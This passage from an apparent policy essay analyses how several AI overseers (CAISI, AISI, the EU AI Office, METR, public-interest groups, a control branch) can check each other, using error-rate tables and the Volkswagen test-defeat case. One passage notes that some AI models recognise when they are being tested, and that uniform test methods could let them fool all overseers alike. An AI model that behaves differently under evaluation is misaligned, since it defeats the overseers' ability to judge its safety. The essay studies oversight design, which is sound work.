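| Rule | Dangerous models released, independent errors | Same, correlation 0.5 | Safe models blocked, independent errors | Same, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 20% | – | 10% | – |
| Either of two may block | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree to block | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |

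Adding a second overseer doesn't automatically make the public safer. If both must agree to block a model, dangerous models get through more often than with one overseer. If either one can block it alone, nearly a fifth of safe models never reach the public.

Whether either overseer should be able to block a model alone, or both should have to agree, depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and the overseers' errors are independent. Letting either overseer block a model stops 1.6 more dangerous models on average than requiring both to agree, but it also blocks about 17 more safe ones. The tradeoff is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is at least 11 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is clearly true for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not for one that sometimes gives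 bad tax advice.

A third overseer allows a majority vote. If the overseers' errors are independent, the majority lets dangerous models through 10.4% of the time and blocks safe ones 2.8% of the time, and both rates are lower than a single overseer's. Alternatively, either of two overseers could pause a model for a few days while both test it again, and a longer ban would require both to agree. But the second round may repeat the first round's mistake if it uses the same test.

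Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows how overseers can make correlated errors. Regulators in Europe and the United States tested cars mainly in laboratories, and Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and reduced emissions during it. Another regulator running the same test would have missed the fraud too. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, measured emissions on ordinary roads and found up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's regulator followed up with its own tests, then joined the federal regulator in refusing to approve new diesel models until Volkswagen explained the emissions. The company confessed in September 2015.

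Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. The international network of AI institutes may therefore do some harm by persuading its members to adopt the same testing methods, even if each method is good. The institutes could reduce this risk by agreeing on how to report results while designing some of their tests separately.

### The rivals that exist

In the Volkswagen case, a private group found evidence that the public regulators had missed, and the regulators had the power to act on it. AI overseers could help one another in the same way, but some can exclude others.

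American states can partly make up for a lenient federal government. If CAISSI kept quiet about an American developer's failings, an auditor under Illinois law could still report that the developer had not followed its own safety framework. But Congress can override state laws, as the draft Great American AI Act would have done for three years. States also can't do much when the federal government is too harsh. Illinois, for example, could not have lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

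Britain's AISI could be a good check on its American counterpart, CAISI, because American officials can't order AISI to suppress a report. AISI could tell the public about faults in American models even while CAISI publishes nothing. But AISI needs Washington's consent to test the newest models, so British officials may avoid publishing anything that would embarrass the White House. The EU's AI Office would be a more reliable check, because developers that sell in Europe are legally required to give it access.

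Public and private evaluators can check each other more directly. METR can examine how AISI ran its July tests, and AISI could repeat some of METR's tests of frontier models. For this to work, each would need the right to publish without the other's approval, and AISI should not choose who reviews its mistakes. But neither could punish the other except by damaging its reputation. Both also depend on developers for access, so if a developer stopped cooperating with both, neither could test its models.

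The article in Just Security recommends a wider group of watchdogs, including "user councils". This would bring in people with different interests and make it harder for a developer or a government to silence them all. But a laboratory's criticism of an overseer has little effect unless someone with power responds.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Public-interest groups could provide a check that doesn't depend on another government office. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued for giving such groups a formal role as a third party alongside the regulator and the company, which they called tripartism. The group would see all the regulator's information, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

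Regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing them, but a close relationship makes capture easier. A government could move its inspectors to a new industry every year, but then they would never get to know the companies well enough to cooperate. If a third party takes part in their discussions, the regulator can keep a good relationship with the company, and the third party can object if that relationship becomes too comfortable.

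Suppose CAISSI found that a model helps people break into hospital networks, and the developer promised to fix it. A group with security-cleared engineers could read the results, ask for a test of the repair and go to court if the developer did nothing. Courts tend to hear developers' complaints about strict overseers but not the public's complaints about lenient ones, and this would partly correct that. The developer would also have to win over both CAISSI and the group to get away with a bad repair.

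If the public interest group that watches a regulator can itself be captured, it needs an overseer too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that other groups could compete to replace it if it served the public badly. That works if those rivals can find out what the group did. If AI tests are classified, they might know only that it approved everything.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Laffont and Tirole's model supports this criticism. In it, both a regulated firm and environmentalists harmed by its pollution can bribe the agency to withhold information from Congress. The firm gains when Congress doesn't know that its technology is low-cost. The environmentalists gain when Congress doesn't know that the technology is high-cost, because Congress then orders lower output, which reduces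 pollution. To reduce the environmentalists' gain from secrecy, Congress raises output when it has no information, but this also increases the profit of a firm with low-cost technology. The two opponents therefore add to each other's influence instead of cancelling it out. This result assumes that Congress can't shut the firm down.

Something similar could happen with AI. A developer wants to hide evidence that its model is dangerous, while a group that wants to slow all AI development may want to hide evidence that the model is safe. If both persuade the overseer to hide evidence, the public learns less than it would if nobody had lobbied the overseer. So groups should be able to add evidence and challenge decisions, but not block publication. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied hearings, where watchdog groups can try to change a regulator's proposal in this way.

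Oversight groups also need money to hire engineers, preferably from more than one donor. Just Security's article suggests an industry-wide fund for independent oversight. Companies should have no say in which groups the fund supports, because they would choose the ones friendliest to them.

### A separate branch for control

Some constitutions create a separate branch to check officials. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, wanted five branches of government, including a control branch. He worried that a legislature would impeach officials too readily if the president's opponents controlled it, and not at all if the president's supporters did.

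Taiwan partly adopted his plan. Its Control Yuan, a separate branch of government, can impeach and censure officials, conduct audits and call for corrective measures. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, suggests a similar authority to control governments' own use of AI. It could stop or restrict an AI system that the government was using without permission. Where a new branch would require too much constitutional change, the legislature could appoint the authority's board, whose members could be dismissed only for good cause.

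A similar body could check AI overseers. It could make CAISI publish a report that officials were suppressing, or order AISI to explain why it gave its agents open access to the internet. It would not need the power to ban models, so it would be less dangerous than the overseers it checked. In the United States, though, the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 would probably prevent Congress from protecting the body's members from dismissal if they exercised executive power.

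Politicians can also disable such a branch without abolishing it, as happened in Taiwan. The president nominates the Control Yuan's members and the legislature confirms them. From early 2005 until 2008, opposition legislators refused to confirm the president's nominees, so the Control Yuan had no members and stopped working. Members of a control body for AI should therefore stay in office until their successors take over.

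Khaitan (2023), in *A Fourth Branch of the State?*, argues that bodies that protect constitutional rules need expertise, independence from those who want to frustrate the rules, and accountability to those who want to uphold them. These criteria help decide whom a control body should answer to. A body whose job includes finding reports that the White House has buried should not answer mainly to the White House. Answering to a committee on which both parties have equal votes would be safer, provided neither party could stop an investigation alone.

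### Three ways rival overseers fail

If two overseers each expect the other to catch dangerous models, both may put less effort into their tests. Suppose each now misses 45% of dangerous models instead of 20%. If their errors are independent, about 20% still get past both, so together they do no better than one careful overseer. The export-control bureau, for example, left the assessment of Anthropic's models to CAISI. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but the public couldn't check either office's work. Each overseer should have to record its own conclusion before it sees anyone else's.

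Developers may also choose the most lenient overseer. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office had a reputation for leniency, and it had a reason to attract firms because their fees funded it. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Regulatory markets, which let AI developers choose their overseer, would create the same temptation. Choosing a lenient overseer helps a developer only if no stricter one can block its model. A government that allows this choice should therefore keep the right to have a second overseer test any model.

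Overseers may make contradictory demands. In September 2026, no developer could meet both AISI's and the White House's demands on early access to new American models. Corrupt overseers can make matters worse. Hiriart and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which officials who each demand a bribe from the same firm together demand too much.

Even honest regulators may interfere with each other. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, modelled two regulators of one firm. Without full coordination, the regulators monitored the firm more than they would have with it, but accepted higher costs from the firm. Similarly, an AI developer could spend months answering two sets of questions while neither overseer insisted on a safer model.

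Overseers can avoid much of this by sharing paperwork. A developer could submit its documents once, for use by every overseer with a legal right to them. The overseers would still have to run some of their own tests and reach their own conclusions. If their orders conflict, the law should state in advance which one applies until a court decides. Otherwise, the developer will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more.
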